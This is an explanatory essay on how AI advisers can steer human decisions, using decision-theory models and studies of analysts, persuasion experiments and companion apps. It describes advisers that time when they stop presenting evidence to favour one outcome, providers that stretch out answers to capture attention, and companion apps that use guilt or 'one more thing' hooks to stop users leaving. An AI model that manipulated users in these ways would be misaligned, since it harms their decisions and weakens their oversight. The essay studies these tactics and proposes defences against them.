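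These figures suggest that many analysts stopped investigating very early, but they can't show that the agent caused this. Every analyst had an agent that favoured an option, and a coin flip determined only which one. Without a comparison group working alone or with a neutral agent, we can't tell whether 39% is high. Analysts in a hurry may skip alternatives no matter who suggests the first option.

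Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake either. When two options are equally defensible, picking the one that somebody has just argued for saves time and may lose nothing. But these choices changed the recommendation, even though none of them was wrong by itself. If weighting by farm supports expanding the programme and weighting by production supports ending it, that is worth knowing before signing anything, and an agent that writes code can run both versions with little extra work. Many of these analysts therefore probably stopped while more checking was still worthwhile.

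Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) contrasts the result with the common assumption that experts keep important decisions for themselves. The analysts seem to have shared that assumption. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, though 77% repeated its arguments. So if a board asks its analysts whether they considered the alternatives, even a sincere yes may be weak evidence that they did.

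KIberblick also reports some limits. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, nearly a third had at most two years' experience, and 17 had already started when the researchers registered their plan. The researchers also told the agent to take sides, which an ordinary agent isn't told to do. But an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so ordinary users may also get advice that favors one side, and it may be the same side for all of them.

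### When advice makes people look longer

Advice can also give people good reason to prolong an inquiry. When reports cost 6 each, for example, the hospital board, which initially leans towards adopting, should adopt if the first report is favourable and ask for another if it is unfavourable. This is the best rule at that price, although an observer might call it biased because the board seeks more advice only when the first report goes against its initial leaning.

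Another example from Chen and colleagues shows both effects in one AI. A clinician sorts patients into three urgent categories, each worth 30 to get right, and a routine one worth 5. Without advice, she spends 0.40 on inquiry. Four times in five, the AI's advice makes a routine case seem more likely, and she cuts her spending to 0.09. The rest of the time, it makes an urgent case seem more likely, and she raises her spending to 0.74. Her average spending falls by almost half, even though some patients get nearly twice as much attention as before. Gross value falls slightly, from 4.59 to 4.57, because she classifies more patients as routine and looks less hard for the urgent ones among them.

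Evidence that people react this way to an AI is thinner. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older work by the psychologist Asher Koriat, in which conflicting cues lowered people's confidence. They also cite a review by Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. These findings suggest that an AI that contradicts you should make you hesitate, but in the film experiments, confidence went up. However, the experimenters didn't record what people thought before they saw the AI's answer, so nobody knows how many of them it contradicted. Many probably had no view, so there was no conflict to lower their confidence.

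The analysts' trial is more informative because some analysts had already taken a side. When the agent argued for the other side, 60% of them switched, and Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's lean raised switching by 53 percentage points. These analysts may have reconsidered carefully, or they may have wanted to get on with the job. To tell which, we would need to know how long they took and whether they checked the agent's argument against the data before switching.

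Chen and colleagues also cite Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) as evidence that AI predictions can crowd out human effort. But Marcoccia and colleagues report that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found people relied less on automated aids when they were accountable for accuracy. So the same AI may shorten one person's inquiry and lengthen another's, depending on what they already believed and who they will have to answer to.

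### Saving effort or trusting too much

When a board stops after reading the AI's opinion, an observer can't tell whether it is sensibly saving effort or trusting the AI too much, but too much trust can leave the board worse off than if it had no AI opinion. The board from the first section, for example, stops after one answer because it thinks the AI is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. If that answer is free and further reports cost 4 each, the board's gross and net value are both 40. Had it known the true accuracy, it would have bought about two more reports on average, for a gross value of 54.1 and a net value of 46.4. With no AI opinion at all, its net value would have been 42.4.

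The board that correctly relied on an opinion that was right six times in seven also lost some gross value, but its net value rose by 6.1. Telling this board how accurate the AI is would change nothing, because it already knows. The overtrusting board would go back to buying reports if it were told.

This suggests testing people by showing them the AI's actual record on questions of the same kind and seeing whether they check more. If they do, they had been trusting it too much. If they don't, the next step is to make checking easier or less expensive. People who were saving effort should then check more, as the clinician does when her tests cost a fifth less. Those who don't check more after either change are probably not weighing the effort or expense of checking at all, and a hospital would have to require the check instead of encouraging it.

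To run such a test, a hospital needs to record what people looked at after the advice as well as what they decided. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking follow-up tests, record reviews, verification and searches for this reason. Breaking the figures down by type of patient would help, because an overall count could look adequate while low-risk patients go untested. The record should also include how the AI gave its advice, since an adviser with a stake in the decision may benefit if the checking stops (see "When the adviser gains from an early end").

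## When the adviser gains from an early end

Suppose the AI that advises the hospital board comes from a company that earns a fee whenever a hospital adopts the new protocol. The AI can report everything honestly and still serve the company's interests by ending the deliberation at a moment that favors adoption.

### A chair who calls the vote

In *A Theory of Influence* (2005; final version published in 2007 as *Influence through ignorance*), Brocas and Carrillo worked out how much this power is worth. In their model, a leader controls the flow of news and a decision maker acts on it. The leader might be the chair of a hiring committee, who can ask for another reference letter or call the vote. Getting a letter takes the chair no money or effort. Everyone reads each letter as soon as it arrives, so the chair and the committee always have the same belief about the candidate.

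The candidate is either good or bad, and the committee can offer a permanent job, offer a one-year contract, or reject the candidate. It offers the permanent job once the probability that the candidate is good reaches a threshold *H*, rejects the candidate below a lower threshold *L*, and offers the contract in between. The chair wants the candidate hired, whether good or bad. The permanent job is worth *x* to the chair, the contract a smaller amount *y*, and a rejection 0.

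The chair's best rule is then:

- At *H*, call the vote, because nothing better can happen.
- Between *L* and *H*, ask for another letter, because the chair can still settle for the contract later.
- At *L*, call the vote if *y* is greater than *x* × *L*/*H*. Otherwise, keep asking until the probability either climbs to *H* or falls practically to zero.

The fraction *L*/*H* is the chance of climbing from *L* to *H* before falling to zero. It follows from the fact that beliefs average to the prior. Before a letter arrives, the average of the probabilities it might lead to, weighted by how likely each is, equals the present probability. (If we expected the letter to raise our probability on average, we should have raised it already.) The same holds for a whole series of letters. So if the probability starts at *p* and must end at either *H* or *L*,

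chance of ending at *H* = (*p* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*)

If the lower end is zero, a chair who holds out for the permanent job gets it with probability *p*/*H*, compared with *p* if the committee always learned the whole truth. Brocas and Carrillo call the chair's gain the "rents of public ignorance". For example, a committee that starts at 1/2 and hires at 2/3 will hire every good candidate and half of the bad ones, which is three quarters of all candidates.

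### The same trick on the hospital board

At its usual starting probability of 0.6, the board would adopt at once, so the AI would end the deliberation before giving any reports. Suppose instead that the board starts at 3/11, or 0.273, where it would decline, and that reports are free and right 80% of the time, as before. The AI stops as soon as the board's probability reaches 0.6, which happens when favourable reports outnumber unfavourable ones by one. Otherwise, it keeps reporting until harm is practically certain.

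The final probability is therefore either 0.6 or about 0, and it must average to 3/11. If *q* is the chance of ending at 0.6,

*q* × 0.6 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = 3/11, so *q* = 5/11

Out of 110 such protocols, 30 work and 80 harm. The board adopts all 30 that work and 20 that harm, so 40% of its 50 adoptions are mistakes. Its expected value is 5/11 × 20 ≈ 9.1. If it had learned the whole truth each time, it would have adopted only the 30 that work, for an expected value of 3/11 × 100 ≈ 27.3.

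The board does better here than it might, because a single report raises its probability from 0.273 to 0.6, past the 0.5 at which it is indifferent. If the AI could release its evidence in smaller pieces, it would stop once the board's probability was just above 0.5. The board would then adopt 6/11 of the protocols, about half of them harmful, and its expected value would be roughly 0, the same as if it had never consulted the AI.

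The board does better when evidence comes in bigger pieces. If each report were right 95% of the time, the first favourable one would raise the board's probability from 0.273 to 0.877, and its expected value would be 23.4. So a board that doubts its adviser's motives should ask for the whole trial at once instead of discussing its findings one by one.

### Right at every moment

The board believes nothing false in this story. It ends 50 deliberations at a probability of 0.6, and the protocol works in 30 of them, so an auditor who compared the board's probabilities with the results would find nothing wrong. The AI's decision to stop is not evidence of a problem the board has missed, because the AI knows only what the board knows.

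The outcome is skewed because the AI keeps presenting reports while the board leans toward declining a protocol, but stops once the board favors adopting it. With more reports, the board would have turned against 20 of those 50 protocols.

A real AI may have read the trials before the conversation starts, in which case its silence does carry information. Brocas and Carrillo also consider a leader who collects news privately and then chooses what to show. If the decision maker knows what the leader wants and can verify whatever the leader shows, she should assume the worst about anything missing. The leader then gains nothing by hiding news, but still gains just as much by choosing when to stop collecting it. A board has less protection against hidden news if it doesn't know about the company's fee or can't check the AI's claims.

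### The quarrel over optional stopping

In optional stopping, a researcher looks at the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether this should affect the conclusions drawn from the data.

Bayesians usually say that the stopping rule doesn't affect what the evidence supports, because it drops out of Bayes' rule, as Parmigiani showed. Error-rate statisticians disagree because they judge a result by how often its method would go wrong, which depends on when the method stops.

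Suppose the AI gives the board one favourable report and stops. If the AI was always going to give exactly one report, a harmful protocol would get a favourable result 20% of the time. If it was going to continue until favourable reports outnumbered unfavourable ones, a harmful protocol would get one 25% of the time. In both cases the board has the same report and the same probability, 0.6. But a statistician who judges the result by its error rate also has to know what the AI would have done if the report had been unfavourable.

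Critics say this makes honest results depend on imaginary misconduct. In *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), the philosopher Deborah Mayo replies that only the procedure the researcher actually followed counts. (QRPs are questionable research practices.) Someone who planned 100 observations and took 100 isn't penalized for the extra ones they might have been tempted to take. That seems right when there is a plan, but people rarely write one down before they start talking to an AI.

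Optional stopping can do far more damage than the small difference between 20% and 25%. Mayo discusses a researcher who tests whether an average is exactly zero and stops collecting data as soon as the result is significant at the usual 5% level. The Bayesians Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage conceded in 1963 that this researcher "will eventually reject any sharp null hypothesis, even though it be true".

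The board has some protection against this, because a harmful protocol has at most a 1 in 4 chance of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of 4, however long the AI continues. Wald's upper boundary limits errors for the same reason. The usual 5% test has no such limit. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) explain in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that a limit like this holds whenever the hypothesis under test is fully specified, as "the protocol harms" is in the board's example.

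The statistician Peter Armitage accepted that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but he thought this counted against them. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) recounts his warning about a man who deliberately stops when the data look bad for a hypothesis: "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". Armitage also pointed out that a Bayesian who starts by treating every possible average as equally likely can be led to near certainty that the average is not zero when it is.

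A Bayesian can reply that this person never gave "exactly zero" a real chance. On average, people are not misled if they believe their priors. De Heide and Grünwald describe how the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder simulated 40,000 experiments, stopping each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. The odds were as accurate as they would have been without optional stopping. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) treats this as a general result for any stopping rule.

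But such results assume that the truth is drawn from the analyst's prior, and many analysts use a standard prior for convenience. De Heide and Grünwald asked several colleagues who used one such prior whether they would accept a bet that it made favourable, and most said no.

The hospital board has the same weakness. Suppose it thinks that 3 in 11 protocols of this kind work, but only 1 in 10 does. Under the AI's rule, it adopts every working protocol and a quarter of the harmful ones, so its expected value is 10 − 22.5 = −12.5, not the 9.1 it predicted. Longer inquiry would have outweighed the bad starting estimate, but the AI stops as early as it can, while that estimate still strongly affects the decision.

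Most of the dispute goes away once we separate two decisions the board faces. It can ignore the stopping rule when deciding what to believe at 0.6, provided it has seen every report and trusts its prior, but it has to consider what the AI would do after every possible report when deciding whether this AI should run its deliberations. Bayesians can agree with this, since comparing 9.1 with 27.3 is itself a Bayesian calculation. Steele (2013), in *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference*, similarly argues that once the data are in, outcomes that didn't happen matter only to classical statistics, but that the full range of possible outcomes is still relevant to both approaches.

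### A cheap way to check

So far the board has depended entirely on the AI for its information. Brocas and Carrillo also let the decision maker pay to find out the truth for herself. The leader then has to keep supplying information until she no longer thinks the truth is worth the price. The leader's gain shrinks as the price falls, and disappears when the price is zero.

In the board's case, suppose that finding out the truth costs *K*. At a probability *μ* above one half, adopting is worth 200*μ* − 100, while finding out first is worth 100*μ* − *K*. The board will therefore check unless *μ* is at least 1 − *K*/100, and the AI has to reach that point before it stops:

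| Cost of finding out | AI stops at | Board adopts | Adoptions that harm | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 0.6 | 45.5% | 40% | 9.1 |
| 20 | 0.857 | 31.8% | 14.3% | 22.7 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 28.4% | 4% | 26.1 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 27.6% | 1% | 27.0 |
| 0 | certainty | 27.3% | 0% | 27.3 |

The board doesn't pay for the check in any of these cases. It benefits because it *would* check, and the AI's rule accounts for that. If the board can instead buy independent reports at the usual price of 4 each, the AI has to continue to 0.96, because the board would buy another report at 0.857.

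This protection works only if the board is willing to check. In the film experiments, people readily accepted wrong answers that were already on the screen. A board that does the same gives the AI as much freedom as a board that cannot check.

A rival adviser can also help. According to USC, where they worked, Brocas and Carrillo found that competition between sources of information reduces the effect and sometimes removes it. For example, a second AI with a stake in the old protocol would have an incentive to continue just when the first had an incentive to stop.

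The leader also needs the decision maker to have limited options. If the board could introduce the protocol in a share of its wards equal to its probability, the AI would gain nothing by stopping at 0.6, because the expected share would be 3/11 no matter when the deliberation ended. A staged introduction is therefore a partial defence if the hospital can manage one.

### Who should control the research?

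In Brocas and Carrillo's model, the leader gets information for free. In Henry and Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), the informer pays for it, as a drug company pays for trials, and an evaluator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on approval. The informer gains from approval whether or not the drug is good.

The paper compares three arrangements, which roughly follow the history of American drug regulation. At first, companies decided when to stop testing and start selling. After a drug called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 106 people, a 1938 law required companies to submit safety data, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more. After the thalidomide disaster, amendments in 1962 moved the system towards one in which the FDA sets its standard of proof before research starts.

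Keeping the right to ask for more can leave the evaluator worse off. Suppose the company behind the board's AI gains 20 if the board adopts, and must now pay 4 for each report. The board again starts at 3/11. If it has promised to adopt at 0.6, the company will pay for one report, because a 4/11 chance of gaining 20 is worth 7.3. If the report is unfavourable, the company gives up. The board's expected value is also 4/11 × 20, or 7.3.

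Without the promise, a board that reached 0.6 would ask for another free report, which would raise its expected value from 20 to 40. The company can foresee that it would therefore need two favourable reports in a row. The chance of that is 20%, which is worth 4.1 to the company, but the reports would cost it 5.5 on average. So the company pays for none, and the board declines and gets 0.

Henry and Ottaviani prove that neither the evaluator nor the informer does worse when the evaluator can commit to a standard. The best standard to commit to is more lenient than the one the evaluator would insist on later, because leniency encourages the informer to continue after bad news.

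They find that the evaluator should have control if research is free and delay costs nothing, because it will then demand the full truth. Once research is costly enough, total welfare is highest when the informer decides when to stop. The evaluator doesn't pay for the trials, so it asks for too many, and companies abandon drugs that deserved more testing.

However, total welfare includes the company's profit. In the model, the evaluator gains nothing from research if the informer decides when to stop, because the informer stops as soon as the evaluator is just willing to approve. A board that cares only about its patients should therefore keep control of that decision and, if necessary, lower its standard. The case for giving an AI control is even weaker when another report costs its provider very little.

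Some providers may gain from an early end whatever the board decides. If the hospital pays a flat fee and the provider pays for the computation, every report the AI doesn't produce saves the provider money. Such an AI has no reason to favour adoption, but it could stop too early on both sides. (An adviser paid by the hour has the opposite incentive, which the next section covers.)

### Stopping is enough

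An adviser could also influence the board by blurring the evidence with vague summaries or delayed results. Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, ask whether this would help the adviser. In their model, evidence arrives continuously, and the sender chooses both how clearly to pass it on and when to stop. The receiver takes the sender's preferred action if her probability is above a threshold. Delay reduces the sender's payoff, and each further day reduces it by at least as much as the day before.

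They prove that the sender can do no better than to pass on all the evidence clearly and persuade only by choosing when to stop. Blurring the evidence can't produce the final beliefs the sender wants any faster on average, and it makes the time needed more variable, which is a disadvantage if each further delay does more harm than the last. Clearer evidence also makes persuasion more likely to succeed, because it lets the sender wait longer for good news.

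This means an honesty test could miss the problem completely. A reviewer could confirm every statement in the transcript and find nothing left out, even though the board had adopted too often. However, the theorem assumes that the sender can't see future evidence. It doesn't cover an AI that has already read the next trial, and such an AI may well gain by concealing what it knows.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

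Plenty of evidence shows that AI can persuade people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about political issues. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. Participants could leave after two turns (a turn is one message and the reply) but stayed for an average of seven, out of a maximum of ten.

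The most persuasive strategy was to supply a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and its advantage persisted after the debaters were coached. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to match the debaters' message length and writing speed.

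The number of turns doesn't explain the AI's advantage. People talked with the restricted AI for 6.4 turns and with the unrestricted one for 6.5, yet the unrestricted one was 4.2 points more persuasive. But this doesn't show whether a given conversation would have persuaded more if it had ended sooner. Comparing short conversations with long ones wouldn't show that either, because people who are open to an argument may also stay longer.

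Neither study tested the theory in this section, because neither varied who decided when to stop. The AI also chose its own arguments, so there was little risk that the next one would hurt its case. Brocas and Carrillo's leader stops because the next piece of news might be bad. That reason applies better to an AI agent that searches the literature or runs an analysis without knowing what it will find. The trial in which Claude Code advised analysts came closer, but it measured the analysts' choices, not when the agent stopped looking.

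Henry and Ottaviani predict that informers give up sooner when approval requires more evidence, and they cite a 2012 experiment with people by Brocas, Carrillo and Thomas Palfrey as support. None of these studies tested whether AI advisers choose when to end a deliberation to suit their own side.

Such an adviser would not be hard to build, and a developer could build one unintentionally. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's opinion, and used it to pick the most persuasive one. A developer could use similar predictions to end a conversation when the next exchange seemed likely to make the person less persuaded. Training an AI on whether users end up agreeing might have a similar effect.

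A direct test would randomly choose which answer an AI agent gains from, show the agent evidence one piece at a time, and let it propose when to stop. If the theory applies, agents that gain from adoption should propose stopping soon after good news and continue after equally strong bad news, and agents that gain from declining should do the reverse. The experimenters would have to compare the two groups, because even a neutral adviser should sometimes require more evidence for one answer than for the other.

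## When the adviser gains from a longer conversation

Now suppose the company behind the hospital board's AI doesn't care what the board decides, but earns money for every round of deliberation. It might show adverts, or bill by the hour as lawyers and consultants do. The board can leave whenever it likes, but that gives it little protection unless it has a good alternative.

### A one-in-ten chance of the truth

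In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2026) study a provider that controls everything a user learns about a question and profits from her attention. The user knows how the provider releases information, loses something for every moment she waits, and can stop and act at any time. She would leave satisfied if the provider answered immediately, but she wouldn't start if she expected it never to answer.

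In the simplest version of the model, the user can absorb information at any speed. Suppose the AI knows whether the protocol works. In each round it tells the board with probability 1/10, and otherwise supplies nothing of use. Knowing the truth would raise the board's expected value from 20 to 60, so each round offers a gain of 1/10 × 40 = 4, which is exactly what the round costs. The value *V* of staying satisfies

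*V* = −4 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × *V*

so *V* is 20, the same as adopting at once. The board is indifferent between staying and leaving. An empty round teaches it nothing about the protocol, so it is just as indifferent a round later. (The model assumes that an indifferent user stays. A provider could make sure of this by telling the truth slightly more often.)

The board waits ten rounds on average. No provider could keep a rational board waiting longer on average, because learning the whole truth is worth 40 to the board and each round reduces its payoff by 4.

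| How the board decides | Wrong decisions | Average rounds | Gross value | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts at once | 40% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Follows its own best rule, with ordinary reports | 5.9% | 2.94 | 54.1 | 42.35 |
| Waits for a provider that profits from each round | 0% | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Hears the truth in the first round | 0% | 1 | 60 | 56 |

The board makes better decisions than it would under its own best rule, because it always learns the truth before it acts. The only harm comes from the delay, which costs 40 instead of about 12. Anyone who judged the AI by gross value, as Chen and colleagues do, would rate it above the board's own rule.

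As with the clinician's tests, the effect on patients depends on who bears the burden. Patients gain 5.9 from the better decisions if a round mostly uses the members' own time, but they lose overall if it mostly delays a working protocol.

Some boards also wait much longer than the average. About one in fourteen waits more than 25 rounds and so spends over 100, which is more than a working protocol is worth. These boards never make a mistake by continuing, because each further round is a fair bet.

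### Why the answer comes all at once

An ordinary report gives the board more than suits the provider. It is worth 20 and takes one round, so the board's net gain is 16. The remaining information is then worth 20 on average, enough to keep the board consulting for five more rounds, so the provider gets six rounds instead of ten.

In their main model, Hébert and Zhong also limit how fast the user can take in information, which gives the provider a stronger reason to prefer rare, decisive signals. In one of their examples, a user thinks two answers are equally likely, gains 1 for choosing the right one, loses 1 for choosing the wrong one, and loses 2 per unit of time. If she controlled the inquiry, she would stop once she was 73% sure. Their equations imply that the provider keeps her until she is about 92% sure. That takes nearly four times as long, and the time she loses cancels out everything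 she gains from the better decision.

The provider can't take her to 92% gradually, because she would leave at 73%. It therefore keeps her at 50% until a signal arrives that is strong enough to carry her past 73%. Hébert and Zhong call this "dilution". They show that if there were only two possible answers and evidence could move her belief only gradually, the provider could do no better than give her the inquiry she would have chosen herself.

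This reverses some of the advice from the previous section. An adviser who gains from adoption can present evidence in small pieces and stop after a convenient one. When the adviser gains from a longer conversation, a steady flow of small findings protects the board, because the board can leave as soon as it has enough evidence. A board that doesn't know which incentive its adviser has should ask for everything at once, which helps in both cases if the AI complies.

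The result also depends on which kind of attention the provider profits from. If it profits from all attention equally, it sticks to the user's question but tells her more about it than she would have chosen to learn. If it profits only from attention to something irrelevant, such as sponsored content, it gives her exactly the useful information she would have chosen, but adds so much irrelevant material that she ends up no better off than if she had never consulted it. A reviewer who looked only at the useful information would find nothing missing.

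### Fixed waits and one more advert

*Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022) sets no limit on how fast the user can absorb information. The provider can always let her learn the full truth before she stops, so she never acts on a mistaken belief. With Hébert and Zhong's limit, she stops when she is 92% sure and is wrong 8% of the time. She gains nothing from the provider in either model.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also ask how the provider should spread out the wait. If early attention is worth more to it than later attention, the best plan is a fixed wait. The board would hear nothing for nine rounds and get the truth in the tenth. If later attention is worth more, the provider does better with something close to the one-in-ten lottery. The cases in between resemble adverts that a viewer can't skip. The user learns nothing during the advert, and when it ends she gets either the answer or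 another advert. She has already sat through the first one by then, so she may as well watch the second.

A fixed wait looks hard to sustain because, after five empty rounds, the truth is still worth 40 to the board, so the provider could break its promise and start another ten-round wait. A board that foresaw this would never start waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the provider can always change its plan so that it has no reason to break it, by letting the user learn something along the way.

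For example, after five rounds the provider could give the board partial findings that move its probability to either 0.8 or 0.2. Learning the rest of the truth is then worth only 20 to the board, so it would leave if the provider tried to keep it waiting more than five further rounds. The provider can't take the findings back. Partial answers therefore don't prove good faith, since a provider that is maximizing the wait may also give them.

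Some advisers gain both from a long conversation and from a particular decision. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that when the choice is between two actions and there are two possible states, as in the board's case, such an adviser does best either to take as much of the user's time as possible or to persuade her all at once at a fixed moment, leaving her enough benefit that she waits until then.

### Somewhere else to go

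All of these results assume that the provider fully controls what the user learns. Suppose instead that the board can buy independent reports at 4 each after it leaves. Without those reports, the board's best option if it left was to adopt on the evidence it already had, which was worth 20. With them, leaving is worth 42.35, so the AI has to offer at least that much to keep the board. Since the truth is worth 60, the AI can keep the board for at most (60 − 42.35)/4 ≈ 4.4 rounds on average.

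Competition between providers can help even more. In *Dynamic Competition for Attention* (Knoepfle 2024), several advisers hold different pieces of information and compete for the same user's time. If each adviser's information is worth less once the others have spoken, there is an equilibrium in which the user learns everything in the shortest possible time. Each adviser there gets attention only in proportion to what its information adds to everyone else's. As the number of similarly informed advisers grows, the user's wait approaches zero.

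In the board's case, two independent reports are worth 23.2 together, so a single provider that held both could stretch them over 5.8 rounds. If two rival AIs held one each, either report would add only 3.2 to the other, which is too little to justify even one round. Neither AI could gain much by holding back. But this is true only if the rivals have different information or would at least undercut each other. Two products that are built on the same model and behave the same way would give the board little choice.

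Knoepfle notes that the results also hold for advisers who want the user to decide well but give no weight to the time she spends, like a department head who wants the chief executive to make good decisions and to keep consulting them. An AI trained only to improve the final decision would fit this description, even if its developer earned nothing from longer conversations.

To be sure of doing no worse than if she had stayed away, the user must also know how quickly the provider releases information. The board might believe that the AI has a one-in-five chance of revealing the truth each round when the chance is actually one in twenty. If the board doesn't revise its belief, it will wait twenty rounds on average, and its net value will be 60 − 80 = −20. A sensible board would grow suspicious after enough empty rounds, but it could lose a good deal first.

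A provider can also exploit an open disagreement with the user about the question. Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024), in *Getting the Agent to Wait*, find that the provider then often gains by first revealing the answer the user already leans towards. Suppose the board thinks the protocol works with probability 0.6, and the company thinks 0.3. If the company promises to tell the board promptly if the protocol works, the board will keep waiting because it thinks the good news is likely, while the company thinks it will probably never have to deliver that news.

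### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

The best evidence on deployed systems comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance rather than advice. Their users often say goodbye before leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp found a goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness app. Long conversations were more likely to contain one.

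They then tested six apps 200 times each. In each test, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and sent a goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, pressure, curiosity or something similar to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none.

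To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a plain farewell or one of five replies modelled on those from the apps. Participants could leave at once by clicking a button, or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
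| Plain farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user by the arm (in text) | 63 | 1.6 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |

The promise of one more thing worked best, by making people curious. Participants who got it didn't expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than the others did. It was just as effective after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. This tactic is the closest to Hébert and Zhong's theory because it keeps people talking by offering information they don't yet have.

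Other participants kept talking when, under the theory, a rational user would just click the button. The researchers closely read 250 conversations that continued after the companion's reply. In 75% of them, the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43%, the person replied politely. People who feel they owe a chatbot a courteous exit can end up worse off than if they had never opened the app, and a courteous AI could exploit the same habit during a deliberation.

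In a separate survey of 1,137 people, the clingiest replies made people much more likely to say they would stop using the app. Replies that promised one more thing had no such effect, so customers' annoyance is unlikely to make companies drop the tactic.

The effects are small in absolute terms. An extra 82 seconds is negligible for a hospital board, and nobody in the experiment had a decision to make. The effects would matter more if they recurred at the end of every session, but De Freitas and colleagues measured only one goodbye per person.

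### Follow-up questions and closing offers

General assistants also prolong conversations, though the evidence is thinner. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. Several had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok instead of a companion app. Participants described AIs that ended each turn with a question, even when the conversation had reached a natural end. One man's ChatGPT companion would send him off to school and ask him to tell it about his day that evening. These people were looking for a relationship, so their experience may not resemble that of someone asking about a treatment protocol.

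*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that covers ordinary small talk and personal questions. It checked 26 models against nine rules, one of which forbids "engagement hooks", meaning any tactic that extends the conversation or encourages return visits beyond what the user asked for. Each of its 969 opening messages was taken or adapted from a real conversation and had led older models to break at least one rule. Grok-3 failed 67.3% of the checks, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6% and GPT-6 Astra 19.2%. These totals cover all nine rules, and the most common failures were hiding that the speaker is an AI, standing in for human relationships, and flattery. The totals are therefore weak evidence about hooks in particular, but they show that a developer can change this sort of behaviour a good deal in under two years.

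A closing offer isn't necessarily a hook. At a probability of 0.857, the board should accept an offer of another independent report, and an AI that failed to mention it would be doing the board a disservice. At 0.96, accepting the same offer lowers the board's expected value by about 3.5. An AI that makes the offer after every answer gives the board no help in telling these cases apart. (Questions that the AI puts to the board are a separate matter, covered in "Rules for an AI that must ask, act, abstain or hand over".)

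The board loses far less by accepting one needless offer than the 22 it loses to a provider that withholds the truth. This smaller loss grows if the board keeps saying yes, which is easy when each offer sounds reasonable and takes only a minute to accept.

### By design or by training?

An AI could prolong conversations because its developer designed it to, or because its developer trained it on users' approval and users approved of warmth, flattery and interest in their lives. Huang and colleagues describe how training on approval can teach a model to manufacture intimacy, citing among other sources OpenAI's account of a 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and over 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented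 its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have prompted the chatbot to send such messages. Still, they suggest how a model could learn to hold people's attention without anyone setting that as a goal.

The case that AI prolongs conversations by design is strongest for companion apps. Most of these companies have a reason to keep people talking because they earn money from subscriptions, purchases and, in three of the six apps, adverts. The manipulative replies appeared after only four exchanges, so they seem to be normal behaviour for those apps. Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium add-ons, gave none. De Freitas and colleagues say this supports the idea that a company's aims shape its app's behaviour.

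But a single contrasting app can't settle the question, since Flourish differs from the others in many ways. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers also chose from the popular characters on display, and Character.ai advertises that its users create the characters. Clingy characters may have become popular because they keep people talking, without developers writing any clingy lines. In Chen and Hiniker's most disturbing case, a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to leave it. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill man in a novel.

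The companies' own statements don't resolve this. Replika's slogan, "The AI companion who cares", is compatible with either explanation. A company could sincerely say that it doesn't optimize for time spent while its training does so indirectly. Knowing how the company chooses between two versions of a model would be more informative. If it picks the one that people talk to for longer, it is selecting for long conversations, even if its engineers don't intend to.

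These studies show that deployed systems prolong conversations and that some of their tactics work, but none shows that a developer intended this. For general assistants, training on approval seems a more likely explanation than deliberate design. For companion apps, deliberate design is plausible. Even if companies didn't design the behaviour, they have profited from it and left it in place, while Flourish operates without it.

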